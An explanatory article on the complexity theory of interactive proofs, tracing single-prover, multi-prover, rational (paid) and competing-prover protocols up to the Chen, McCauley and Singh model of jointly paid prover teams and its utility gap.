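# Multi-prover rational interactive proofs: what a verifier can learn from a team of provers it pays jointly

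## One prover, several provers and a paid prover: the background up to 2012

In a multi-prover rational interactive proof, a weak computer gets the answer to a hard yes-or-no question from several powerful computers, called provers, that it does not trust. It questions them separately and pays them as a team, and their total pay is highest on average only if their answer is right. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) introduced the idea by combining two older ones. In the 1980s, cryptographers worked out what a questioner gains by keeping two provers apart, and *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) showed how to pay a single prover so that it earns the most by being honest.

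In the situation behind all of this work, someone with a laptop wants to know whether any setting of a logical formula's 300 true-or-false variables makes the formula true. A stranger with unlimited computing power offers to help. If the stranger says yes, the laptop's owner can ask for the setting and check it quickly. If the stranger says no, the obvious evidence is a list of all 2^300 settings showing that each one fails, and that list has more entries than the observable universe has atoms. The owner needs another way to check whether a "no" is true.

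In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and separately Babai, proposed what is now called an interactive proof, a conversation between a verifier and a prover. The verifier is trusted but weak. It flips coins in private and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The prover can compute the answer but is not trusted. Completeness requires that if the true answer is yes, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. Soundness requires that if the true answer is no, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3. The exact fractions matter little, because the verifier can repeat the protocol and go by the majority. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund write the definition with error probabilities below 2^-n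 for a question of length n.

In one early protocol, a prover tries to show that two networks are different, meaning that relabelling the nodes of one cannot turn it into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of them by a coin flip, shuffles its labels and asks which network the shuffled copy came from. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the copy gives no information about the coin flip, so the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. The course notes *Lecture Notes 22* credit the result to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson and date it to 1987.

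### The classes of problems

Complexity theorists measure the power of a proof system by the set of problems it can handle. A problem here is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, and n is the length of the question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in n. Five larger classes matter for what follows.

| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
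| NP | Problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time | Satisfiability: does some setting of the variables make this formula true? |
| PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Quantified satisfiability: two players take turns setting the variables, one aiming for "true" and the other for "false"; can the first always win? |
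| EXP | Problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, 2^p(n) steps for some polynomial p | Does this program stop within t steps, with t given in ordinary digits? |
| NEXP | Problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of exponential length, checkable in exponential time | Oracle-3SAT: can one fill in an enormous table of bits so that it passes every check on a list? |
| coNEXP | Problems whose "no" answers have such proofs | Does every way of filling in that table fail some check? |

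Lyuu (2006) presents quantified satisfiability, one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, as exactly this two-player game. Babai and his co-authors used Oracle-3SAT, where the input is a short formula B and the problem is to decide whether a suitable table A exists. The table has one bit for every string of a certain length, so a length of 200 gives 2^200 entries. For every value of a longer string w, whose last part names three entries of the table, B must be true with those three bits filled in. The completed table proves a "yes" answer, but it is too long for anyone to send or for a polynomial-time verifier to read.

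It is known that P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP, where A ⊆ B means that B contains A. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with polynomially many bits of memory has at most exponentially many states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it is in a loop. EXP also lies inside coNEXP, because a machine that can find the answer in exponential time can also reverse it.

Theorists have proved that some of these classes differ. P is smaller than EXP by the time hierarchy theorem. Arora and Barak's *Complexity Theory* (2006) gives the standard proof by diagonalisation, which constructs a problem on which every faster machine goes wrong somewhere. NP is smaller than NEXP for similar reasons. However, no one has separated two neighbours in the chain. Chen and colleagues call it widely believed that PSPACE ≠ EXP, EXP ≠ NEXP and NEXP ≠ coNEXP, and each comparison below between kinds of proof system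 depends on a belief of this sort. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still describes the P versus NP question as unsolved in late November 2026, and in October *Unitary complexity in polynomial space* (2026) still discussed EXP = NEXP as a possible assumption. Such beliefs can be wrong. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), the long-standing Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. It conjectured that satisfiability, an NP problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Because it was about the speed of algorithms for that one problem, its refutation does not change the order above.

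### IP = PSPACE

For a few years interactive proofs looked only slightly stronger than ordinary written ones. According to the dates in *Lecture Notes 22*, three results changed that view within a month. Nisan announced on 27 November 1989 that several provers could prove the results of counting problems. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan did the same with one prover on 13 December, and Shamir showed on 26 December that IP, the class of problems with single-prover interactive proofs, equals PSPACE.

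The technique behind the December results also solves the laptop owner's problem. Every "or" in the formula can be rewritten using "and" and "not". Replacing each "and" by multiplication and each "not f" by 1 − f then gives a polynomial that equals 1 on settings that satisfy the formula and 0 on all others, so the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the polynomial adds up to zero over all 2^300 settings. The prover states this total, then sends a polynomial g in the first variable alone, which it gets by summing over the other 299. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the stated total, draws a random number r, and asks the prover to justify the value g(r) in the same way, with the first variable fixed at r. After 300 steps no variables remain to be summed over, and the verifier evaluates the original polynomial itself at the random numbers it has drawn.

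A prover who starts from a false total has to send a false g to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, so when the verifier draws r from a large enough range, the false g almost certainly gives a false value there, and the prover must lie again. This continues until the last step, where the verifier can detect the lie on its own. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can compute the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier by going through all possible conversations one at a time, so a verifier with a single prover can't decide any problem outside PSPACE.

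### Two provers in separate rooms

In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) gave the verifier a second prover. The two provers may agree on any plan beforehand, but once the questioning starts, neither can send the other a message or see the other's questions. Police rely on the same isolation when they question two suspects in separate rooms to check an alibi the pair has rehearsed.

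Suppose the suspects claim to have spent the evening in a restaurant. A suspect on his own can invent details as he goes along. If he says he sat by the window and a later question makes that awkward, he can change the rest of his story to fit. With two suspects, the detective can ask the first a hundred questions, then pick one at random and ask the second the same question. The second suspect doesn't know the other ninety-nine, so his reply can depend only on that question and the plan they rehearsed. If the first suspect strayed from the plan in just one reply, the detective has a one-in-a-hundred chance of picking that question. If the detective repeats the procedure a thousand times and the first suspect strays each time, the pair will escape detection with probability 0.99^1000, which is less than one in 20,000.

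Two isolated provers must therefore in effect choose their answer to each possible question in advance, which is why they are more useful than one. *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, proves that several isolated provers can prove exactly what a verifier could check by reading a few randomly chosen places in one huge book of answers, written before the first question. The verifier has to run repetitions of such a protocol one after another. Fortnow and colleagues had at first assumed that it could run many copies side by side and treat them as independent, as it can with one prover. This turned out to be false, and they had to withdraw the proofs that relied on it.

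The book also gives an upper bound on MIP, the class of problems with multi-prover interactive proofs. It is an exponentially long proof of a "yes" answer, and a machine with exponential time can check it by going through every possible sequence of the verifier's coin flips, so MIP is contained in NEXP. Babai and colleagues proved that the two classes are equal and that two provers are enough. For Oracle-3SAT, their verifier has the provers hold the table A as a polynomial, tests at random points that the values they give come from a polynomial of low degree, and then applies the summing method of the previous section to all the checks together.

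The provers in an MIP protocol only try to get a "yes" accepted, a limitation that becomes important once provers are paid. When the verifier rejects, it learns only that these provers failed to convince it, and they may have failed on purpose. Babai and colleagues point out that dishonest provers can lose even when the true answer is "yes". For a PSPACE problem, the verifier can get round this by asking for a proof of the "no", because the complement of every PSPACE problem is also in PSPACE. If NEXP ≠ coNEXP, the verifier cannot do this for the hardest problems in NEXP.

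### Oracles, and questions asked all at once

The exact power of paid teams is easiest to express with oracles. An oracle is a black box that answers any question of a certain type in a single step, and P^NP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve if it can question an oracle for NP. These questions are called queries. They are adaptive if the machine can use earlier answers to choose later queries, and non-adaptive if it must write out all its queries before it sees any answer. Two bars mark the non-adaptive version of the class, P^||NP.

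The manager of a factory with seven jobs wants to know the largest number of them the factory can finish by Friday. Whether it can finish at least k of them is an NP question, since a timetable proves a "yes". If the largest number is 5, the manager can find it with three adaptive queries, asking first about 4 (yes), then 6 (no), then 5 (yes). If the manager has to submit three such queries together, say about 2, 4 and 6, the answers yes, yes and no leave both 4 and 5 possible. To be sure of the number without adapting, the manager has to ask about every k from 1 to 7.

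The same arithmetic holds for any yes-or-no queries. Three adaptive queries can branch into at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different ones, and a machine can submit all seven at once. If the number of adaptive queries is fixed, giving up adaptivity adds only a fixed number of queries, but this method would need about 2^100 non-adaptive queries to replace a hundred adaptive ones. For bounded numbers of queries to an NP oracle, the complexity theorist Richard Beigel describes the adaptive and parallel classes as "(probably) different".

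Square brackets give the number of queries. P^||NEXP[O(1)] contains the problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve with a constant number of non-adaptive queries to a NEXP oracle, and P^||NEXP allows polynomially many. In EXP^||NP the machine has exponential time, so it can write exponentially long queries, which makes the NP oracle much more powerful than it would be with polynomial-length queries.

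Researchers also use oracles to test proof methods. A result relativises if it still holds when every party, including the verifier and provers, can query the same arbitrary black box. Fortnow and colleagues constructed a black box relative to which even some problems in coNP, the class of complements of NP problems, have no multi-prover proofs. MIP = NEXP therefore does not relativise, and any proof of it has to use the details of the computation, as converting formulas into polynomials does.

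### A prover who works for money

Azar and Micali present their idea through a story in which Merlin tires of teaching King Arthur for free and asks for wages. Their prover is rational, rather than honest or malicious, and does whatever brings the highest expected payment. At the end of the conversation, the verifier computes a reward between zero and a fixed budget from the messages and its own coin flips. The protocol is correct if the prover can maximise its expected reward only by leading the verifier to the right answer. The verifier relies on this incentive and accepts the answer without checking it.

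Their main example is counting: how many of the 2^n settings of n variables satisfy a given formula? The prover sends a number y. The verifier picks one setting at random and looks whether it satisfies the formula. It then treats y/2^n as if it were a weather forecaster's stated chance of rain, and the random setting as the next day's weather, and it pays for the forecast by a formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950:

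S(D, w) = 2D(w) − (the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in D) − 1

Here D is the reported set of probabilities and w is what happened. If a formula has three variables and six of the eight settings satisfy it, the true probability is 0.75. If the prover reports 0.75, the squares of the two probabilities add up to 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. It scores 1.5 − 0.625 − 1 = −0.125 when the random setting satisfies the formula and 0.5 − 0.625 − 1 = −1.125 when it does not, an average of −0.375. If it claims that all eight settings satisfy the formula, and so reports a probability of 1, it scores 0 with probability 0.75 and −2 with probability 0.25, an average of −0.5. The verifier adds 2 to every score so that the payment is never negative, which changes none of the comparisons.

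In general, a prover who reports q when the truth is p scores −2p(1 − p) − 2(q − p)² on average. Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. So the prover maximizes its average score by reporting the truth, whatever the formula, and the verifier needs one random setting and a little arithmetic to compute the score.

The same expression shows how weak the incentive can be. A prover whose count is off by a single setting loses 2/4^n, which for a hundred variables is about 10^-60 of a unit of money. A prover who always maximises its payment will still get the count right. Chen and colleagues object that a real prover may well "get lazy" when the loss is that small, and return a default answer without computing anything. The guarantee also assumes that the prover can find the answer, and Azar and Micali leave open whether a verifier could tell a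 capable prover from an ignorant one.

These assumptions make verification faster. The prover can settle a counting problem by sending a single number, which also settles whether more than half of the settings satisfy a formula. A classical prover cannot do as much with one message unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes built on top of NP, collapses to a low level, which most theorists do not expect. Rational proofs with a constant number of rounds, each a message from the prover followed by coin flips from the verifier, cover exactly the counting hierarchy. Its first level consists of majority questions like the one above, and each further level consists of majority questions about computations that may query an oracle for the level below. Azar and Micali show that k rounds suffice for level k and never reach beyond level 2k + 1.

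To prove this, Azar and Micali had to deal with a prover who might lie on one question to earn more on later ones. An honest forecast's average score, −2p(1 − p), is −0.5 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain event, so a prover gains if a false early answer makes a later event easier to predict. Azar and Micali first suppose that the verifier has k separate provers and asks each a single question, so no prover has later payments to influence. They then replace the k provers with one and shrink the payments from question to question. If Δ is the smallest immediate loss from any lie, each payment is Δ/(1 + Δ) times the one before. All future gains together then come to less than Δ, so a lie always lowers the prover's total expected payment.

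Paying a single prover reduces the number of rounds needed, but it does not enlarge the class of problems that can be solved with polynomially many rounds. RIP, the class of problems with rational interactive proofs, equals PSPACE, just as IP does. RIP contains PSPACE because the verifier can ask the prover to declare "yes" or "no", have it prove the declaration by an ordinary interactive proof, and pay it only if the proof succeeds. PSPACE contains RIP because a machine with polynomial memory can calculate what a payment-maximising prover would send at each step.

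In the proof for the counting hierarchy, one paid prover could replace k paid provers if the payments were carefully reduced. Azar and Micali did not know whether such a replacement is always possible, and they left open whether several rational provers are more powerful than one. Ben-Or and colleagues had left the same question open for unpaid provers in 1988. The proof that MIP = NEXP soon showed that several unpaid provers are more powerful than one, provided that PSPACE ≠ NEXP. The question for paid provers was still open in 2012.

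## Competing provers: refereed games up to 1997 and their later uses

In 1988 Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz proposed that the verifier question two competing provers, a yes-prover who claims that the answer is yes and a no-prover who claims that it is no. The verifier exchanges private messages with each of them and then declares one the winner. Complexity theorists call this a refereed game, or an interactive proof with competing provers, and write RG for the class of problems that such games can decide. The game is zero-sum because one prover wins exactly when the other loses. Chen, McCauley and Singh class it as a game of conflict, in contrast to games of cooperation such as MIP. Neither label fits their later model, in which the verifier pays each prover separately.

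A refereed game decides a problem if, on every input, the prover arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3, whatever the other prover does. The verifier therefore depends on that prover to use its winning strategy. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) explicitly assumes that the prover who is right follows the protocol, while the other may do anything. The verifier need not know beforehand which prover is right, but if that prover is lazy, ignorant or bribed, the verifier cannot rely on the verdict.

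In a refereed game, unlike in an MIP protocol, a "no" verdict is as reliable as a "yes", because a capable prover argued for each. Swapping the two provers' roles turns a protocol for a problem into a protocol for its complement, so RG contains the complement of every problem in it.

The verifier also has less need to keep competing provers apart. A team that wants to deceive the verifier would use any channel it had. With competing provers, the right prover's strategy works whatever its opponent does with the messages the opponent has, so the two can talk freely as long as the right prover keeps its own messages to itself and ignores what its opponent tells it.

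### Public messages

The power of a refereed game depends on what the provers see and remember. The table counts exchanges (a question to a prover and its answer), which the original papers call rounds.

| What the provers know | Exchanges | What the verifier can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Both see every message | Polynomially many | PSPACE |
| Each sees only its own messages | One | PSPACE |
| Each sees only its own messages | Polynomially many | EXP |
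| As above, but the yes-prover forgets | Polynomially many | NEXP |
| As above, but the no-prover forgets | Polynomially many | coNEXP |
| As above, but both forget | Polynomially many | At least EXP^NP |

Quantified satisfiability shows how the public game works. Take the formula

(x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

and let the yes-prover choose x, then the no-prover y, then the yes-prover z. The yes-prover wants the formula to come out true, and it can always manage this. It sets x to true, which takes care of the first bracket, waits for y, and gives z the opposite value, which takes care of the other two. The verifier only has to put the three values into the formula. If the yes-prover has to choose z before the no-prover chooses y, the no-prover copies the value of z and wins.

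Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that games of this kind, with polynomially many public moves, decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. They called the model alternation because "there is a value" and "for every value" alternate. Polynomial space is enough because a machine can go through the lines of play one at a time, as it can with the conversations of a single prover. It stores only the current line and, for each move in it, the results of the alternatives already tried.

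*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys variants of these games. Papadimitriou replaced the no-prover with a player who tosses fair coins, and the class was still PSPACE. Babai and Moran also required a gap between winning probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the proof that IP = PSPACE shows that the class is still PSPACE with this requirement. With public messages, then, a strategic opponent does not enlarge the class beyond what a verifier can get from one prover and coin flips.

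A public game between competing provers can greatly reduce how much the verifier reads. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed that for every PSPACE problem, the two provers can encode their moves so that the verifier reads only a constant number of bits of the debate and flips a number of coins proportional to log n, where n is the input length. If the answer is yes, the prover arguing for yes always wins. If it is no, the prover arguing for no wins with probability at least 2/3. Later proposals for debate between AI systems start from the public game.

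### Private messages

Suppose the verifier asks for y and z privately, so that neither prover sees the other's choice. If the yes-prover picks a fixed z, a no-prover who guesses it can choose the same value for y and win. If the yes-prover tosses a coin for z, it wins half the time, whatever y is. When choices are hidden, the provers therefore have to randomise, and best play gives each of them a probability of winning.

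Privacy lets the verifier check one prover against information it has from the other. Feige and Kilian used this in 1997 to settle the power of refereed games, and Kol and Raz build on their method in a protocol that needs a single exchange. The provers disagree about the output of a circuit, a network of logic gates in layers, with the input at the bottom and one output gate at the top. The yes-prover claims that the output is 1, and the no-prover claims that it is 0. A layer may have exponentially many gates, too many for the verifier to read, so the protocol uses a low-degree polynomial determined by the layer's values, just as the proof that IP = PSPACE uses one determined by a formula's truth values. The summing method from that proof reduces checking one value of a layer's polynomial to checking two values of the polynomial for the layer below.

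The verifier sends each prover its own set of random points and curves. The two sets meet at places that the verifier keeps secret: a curve that goes to one prover passes through a point, or crosses a line, that goes to the other. Each prover replies with polynomials that describe the values along its curves, and the verifier checks them from the bottom up:

1. It knows the input, so it calculates one true value in the lowest layer by itself.
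2. It compares this value with the yes-prover's polynomial for a curve through that point. The yes-prover does not know which point on the curve the verifier will check, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false polynomial almost certainly fails.
3. A polynomial that passes gives the verifier true values elsewhere on the curve, and from these it calculates what the no-prover's next polynomial must equal at a secret point.
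4. It goes on like this, checking the two provers in turn, until it reaches the output gate or some polynomial fails. The prover who sent the failing polynomial is the liar.

Suppose a prover sends a false straight-line polynomial in place of the true one, and there are 101 possible points on the line. The two polynomials agree at one point at most, so the verifier misses the lie with probability at most 1/101. A prover who knew the secret point could choose a false polynomial that matches the true one there. The risk does not grow with the number of layers, because the honest prover sends no false polynomials and the verifier goes wrong only if it misses the liar's first one. Kol and Raz choose the range of values large enough to keep the error below 1/log s for a circuit of size s.

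For a circuit of size s with d layers, the protocol exchanges roughly d bits, times a power of log s. A PSPACE problem has a circuit of exponential size but only polynomial depth, so the total is polynomial and one exchange is enough. A problem in EXP, however, may need exponentially many layers. Kol and Raz show that r exchanges reduce the factor d to d^(1/r). With 2^100 layers, a hundred exchanges reduce this factor to 2. Polynomially many exchanges therefore suffice for every problem in EXP.

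### Solving the game

For the reverse direction, an exponential-time machine has to work out which prover wins under best play. It can write down the whole game tree, because polynomially many messages of polynomial length produce at most exponentially many histories. Listing every strategy would take too long, however, because a full-sized protocol has doubly exponentially many. For example, suppose a prover gets one of four questions, answers yes or no, then gets one of four further questions and answers yes or no again. A strategy fixes an answer to each of the 4 opening questions and each of the 16 pairs of questions, so there are 2^20 strategies, about a million.

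Koller and Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree, provided that the players remember everything they have seen and done. The standard form, published with von Stengel in 1994, has one variable for each possible history of a prover's own messages. In the small example there are 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 of these, including the empty one. Each variable is the probability that the prover makes all of its own moves in that history, given the questions. After any question, the probabilities of the replies must add up to the probability of the history before it. These constraints are linear, and so is the probability of winning against a fixed opponent. Finding the strategy with the best guaranteed chance of winning is therefore a linear program, which can be solved in time polynomial in its size. The tree is exponentially large, so the calculation takes exponential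 time, and RG = EXP.

With only one exchange, the machine needs only polynomial memory. Feige and Kilian gave a complicated algorithm for this. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) gives a simpler and more general one, using the multiplicative weights method. It adjusts the strategies in many small steps, each shifting probability towards answers that do well against the opponent, until they are close to optimal. A parallel computer can do this quickly, and a machine with polynomial memory can simulate a fast parallel computation even when its input, here the list of all questions and answers, is exponentially long. Gutoski noted that the method seems to work only for a single exchange, and in 2010 he described the power of a fixed number of messages larger than two as an open question.

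The algorithm finds only approximately optimal strategies, but these are good enough because the right prover wins with probability at least 2/3, so a small error cannot change the verdict. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* proves that computing the exact value of a one-move game described by a short circuit is EXP-hard. For games with one exchange, the size of the winner's margin therefore makes the difference between PSPACE and EXP, if the two classes differ.

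### Provers who forget

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied provers with imperfect recall, which must act with partial or no memory of the earlier exchanges. Such a prover is more useful to the verifier than one that remembers everything.

The detective who questions two isolated suspects about an evening in a restaurant would learn as much from one suspect who forgot each question as soon as he answered it. This suspect's answer to "Where did you sit?" could not depend on what he had said before. He might toss a coin beforehand to choose between two stories, but he would then keep to the one he chose, so he would answer from a fixed table, as two isolated suspects do. Gutoski therefore treats a forgetful prover as a team of isolated provers. A verifier can simulate a forgetful prover by putting each question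 to a different member of such a team.

If the yes-prover forgets and the no-prover remembers, the verifier can decide any problem in NEXP by running an MIP protocol with the yes-prover alone, as though each question went to a different prover. Feigenbaum and colleagues showed that the verifier cannot decide anything more. If the no-prover forgets instead, the class is coNEXP, by the same argument with the roles reversed.

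Two forgetful provers act as two exponentially long tables that the verifier can check against each other. This is enough to decide any problem in EXP^NP. Suppose the provers disagree about the result of an exponential-time computation that queries an NP oracle. Each prover's table contains a full record of the run, including the oracle's answers and a proof of each "yes". The verifier searches for the first place where the two records differ. If they differ at an ordinary step of the machine, the verifier can check that step directly. If they differ at an oracle answer, both records contain the same query, and the prover that recorded "yes" must have a valid proof in its table, which the verifier tests as in an MIP protocol. The exact power of such games is unknown. Feigenbaum and colleagues placed it between EXP^NP and the second level of the exponential hierarchy, which consists of questions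 such as whether one exponentially long table can beat every opposing one.

Forgetting also makes the games harder to solve. Koller and Megiddo proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee itself a given payoff, even when the whole game tree is given as input.

### Two servers and one disputed step

Most later uses of refereed games involve ordinary computations that are too long for the person who wants the answer to run. In Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), a client gives the same program to several servers and gets the correct result as long as at least one of them is honest. If the servers agree, the client accepts their result. If two disagree, the client looks for the step where their computations diverge.

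Suppose the program takes one million steps. Each server can produce a fingerprint of its machine's entire memory after any step. The fingerprint is a collision-resistant hash, a short string that anyone can compute from the data and for which it is infeasible to find two different sets of data with the same string. The servers agree about the memory at the start and disagree about it at the end. The client asks both for the fingerprint after step 500,000. If the fingerprints match, the client continues with the later half of the run. If they differ, it continues with the earlier half.

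If one server went wrong at step 600,000, the client finds that the fingerprints match at step 500,000, differ at 750,000 and 625,000, match at 562,500, and so on. Each question halves the stretch in dispute, so a program of a million steps takes at most twenty questions to each server, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. The client then knows that the fingerprints match after step 599,999 and differ after step 600,000. A program of a trillion steps would take forty questions to each server.

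The client now carries out step 600,000 itself. The memory may be far too large to send, but a single step touches only a few cells. The servers can compute the fingerprint as a tree, hashing the cells in pairs, then the hashes in pairs, and so on until one string remains. A server can then prove what a cell contained by sending the cell and one hash for each level, which is about thirty hashes for a billion cells. The client performs the step, updates the fingerprint and sees which server reported it correctly. If a dishonest server sends fingerprints that sometimes match the other server's and sometimes differ, the search may miss the first error, but it still ends at a step that the dishonest server got wrong.

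Because of the hash, the guarantee holds only against servers that cannot find two sets of data with the same fingerprint, whereas Feige and Kilian's protocols hold against provers with unlimited computing power. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal paper, also contains a one-exchange protocol without this restriction, for computations that a parallel computer can do quickly. Every one-exchange protocol known at the time for a single server relied on a limit to the server's computing power. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for Windows programs, called Quin, tried it on live cloud servers and found it practical.

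The client has to worry more when the servers agree than when they disagree. Two servers that run the same faulty software, or belong to the same dishonest owner, return the same wrong result, so the client never starts the search.

### Refereed Learning

In the delegation protocol, the client knows the program and can check any step of it. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses two competing provers where the verifier has no program to check. For example, a researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact and wants the more accurate one. She can query both models, but checking a prediction for even one protein takes a laboratory experiment. The inputs are strings of d bits, and a model's loss is the probability that it is wrong on a randomly drawn input.

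Testing both models on a random sample does not reveal which is better when both are very accurate. If they differ on only a thousand of 2^100 possible inputs, a random sample will almost never contain one of those inputs, and only those inputs determine which model is better. At least one model is wrong on each of them. The researcher therefore needs a sample of the inputs on which the models differ, and she cannot find those inputs on her own.

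Canetti and colleagues obtain the sample by a version of the halving search. To establish a sum over all 2^d inputs, one prover states the total and the totals of the two halves. The other prover points to a half whose stated total is false, if there is one, and the procedure repeats on that half. After d steps a single input remains, and the verifier checks it with one query. A prover who misstated the total must have misstated at least one half at every step, so the last query reveals the error. The verifier can then use sums checked this way to draw a random input correctly. It picks a random number between 0 and 1, asks the provers at which input the running total of the probabilities passes that number, and checks the reply with two more sums.

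The provers then report what they claim are the true values for the sampled inputs. If they disagree on any of them, the verifier runs one experiment to find the true value for one disputed input, and believes the prover who was right about it on all the rest. The main theorem is that for any ε > 0 the verifier, with any desired probability below 1, chooses a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. It makes a single query to the ground truth, and its running time and communication are polynomial in d and 1/ε. For losses that count some errors as worse than others, the factor is 3 + ε.

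With a single prover, the verifier would need the true value at almost every input to do comparably well, because the prover can leave out the inputs on which its preferred model fails and no competitor would point them out.

This precision requires more computation from the provers. If they can only query the models, they may have to try all 2^d inputs, since two models may differ in just one or two places. Even provers who can read the models' code cannot in general work in polynomial time unless satisfiability has a fast algorithm, because they could use a protocol of this kind to solve it. The provers can work efficiently when the models depend on only about log d of the input bits and everyone knows which bits these are.

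The theorem, like the others in this line of work, assumes one honest prover. Canetti and colleagues think that the guarantees often still hold when both provers are merely strategic and have opposite goals. As evidence, they cite a company that already uses one of the 2013 delegation protocols commercially to give competing agents a reason to tell the truth. They add that large rewards for the prover whose model the verifier adopts, and harsh penalties for a prover whose opponent exposes an inconsistency, would make honesty worthwhile. They offer this as an argument about incentives and do not prove it.

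## 2016: a team of provers paid together

In 2016 Chen, McCauley and Singh answered Azar and Micali's open question by showing that, under the usual beliefs about complexity classes, a verifier that pays for its answers can learn more from several provers than from one, if it keeps them apart and pays them as one team. They had in mind online labour markets such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where customers often check one worker's answer against another's. The workers have probably never met and cannot talk to each other, but they are in effect a team because their answers need to match.

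### The model

The verifier must decide whether a question x of length n belongs to L, the set of questions whose answer is "yes". As in an MIP protocol, it can question polynomially many isolated provers, P1, P2 and so on, over private channels. The verifier and the provers all know x.

In the first round each prover sends the verifier a message, and in the second the verifier sends one to each prover. They alternate like this for at most polynomially many rounds. P1 first sends the answer bit c, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Because the provers go first, c cannot depend on the verifier's coin flips.

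After the last round, the verifier computes a total payment R(x, r, m) from the question x, its coin flips r and the list m of all messages. The payment lies between −1 and 1, with negative payments being fines, and the provers know the function R in advance. A verifier that cannot collect fines can pay (R + 1)/2 instead, which does not change how strategies compare. The verifier then outputs c, regardless of the other messages. Chen and colleagues could have let it work out its own answer from the messages without enlarging the class of problems, but tying the output to c makes it easier to say how much a wrong answer costs the team.

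A prover's strategy lays down what it sends in each round after every possible history of its own messages. A strategy profile s contains one strategy for each prover, and the provers agree on it before the protocol starts. Its value is the average payment over the verifier's coin flips:

u(s) = E[R(x, r, m)], where m is the conversation that results from s and r.

The provers choose a profile with the highest value. How they divide the money doesn't affect this choice, as long as they fix the shares beforehand. The protocol is a multi-prover rational interactive proof, or MRIP protocol, for L if, for every question x, every profile with the highest possible value gives c = 1 exactly when x belongs to L. MRIP also refers to the class of problems that have such protocols.

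The word "every" before "profile" is necessary. If two profiles tied for the highest payment and one of them gave the wrong answer, the provers would have no reason to prefer the other. They also gain nothing by choosing at random among profiles, because their average payment would then be an average of those profiles' payments.

If all the provers could see all the messages, one prover could play every part, and the team could prove no more than a single paid prover. Isolation therefore matters as much here as in a classical multi-prover proof (MIP). When the true answer is "no", soundness protects an MIP verifier against any cheating provers, even bribed ones. In an MRIP protocol, however, the team can always deceive the verifier by having P1 send the wrong bit, though it then earns less on average. The team will therefore lie if someone offers it a bribe larger than that loss.

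### Turning "yes" into "no"

This guarantee is weaker, but it covers both answers. Suppose the verifier has an MRIP protocol for the question "Is there a table that passes every check?" and wants to ask "Does every table fail some check?" It lets P1 answer the new question, flips the answer bit, and then follows the old protocol, including the payment. Any profile for the old protocol becomes a profile for the new one if P1 sends the opposite first bit, and the provers earn the same on average with either profile. The best profiles for the new protocol are therefore the best profiles for the old one with that bit flipped. The old ones answer the old question correctly, so flipping the bit gives the correct answer to the new question. The number of provers, the number of rounds and the loss from a wrong answer all stay the same. The complexity class MRIP is therefore closed under complement.

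An MIP verifier cannot do this, because its provers may fail on purpose. MIP is closed under complement only if NEXP = coNEXP, which few theorists believe.

### The utility gap

Nothing in the definition so far fixes how much a wrong answer costs. The loss might be half the budget or a billionth of a cent. Chen and colleagues measure it by the utility gap. A protocol has utility gap α(n) if, for every question of length n, every best profile s and every profile s′ with the opposite answer bit,

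u(s) − u(s′) > 1/α(n).

A larger α(n) gives a weaker guarantee. With a constant gap, the loss stays above some fixed amount however long the question is. With a polynomial gap it may shrink like 1/n or 1/n³, and with an exponential gap it may shrink like 1/2^n. Every MRIP protocol has at least an exponential gap, because a polynomial-time verifier can compute payments with only polynomially many digits and flip only polynomially many coins, so any two different average payments differ by at least 1/2^q(n) for some polynomial q.

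Only wrong answers count towards the gap. Azar and Micali had earlier set a stricter condition, under which a prover loses substantially for any departure from its best strategy. Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald objected that hardly any useful protocol meets this condition, and that Azar and Micali's own did not. Chen and colleagues agree. For example, a team can give the true answer and then change its proof so slightly that the verifier rejects with probability only 1/2^100. The team loses almost nothing, and the change does no harm because the verifier already has the right answer.

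A gap also means little unless the budget is fixed, which is why every payment has to lie between −1 and 1. If the verifier multiplied all payments by n², a loss of 1/n² would become a loss of 1, and a polynomial gap would look constant although the protocol had not improved. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, point out that Azar and Micali used polynomially growing budgets, so one has to rescale their figures before comparing them.

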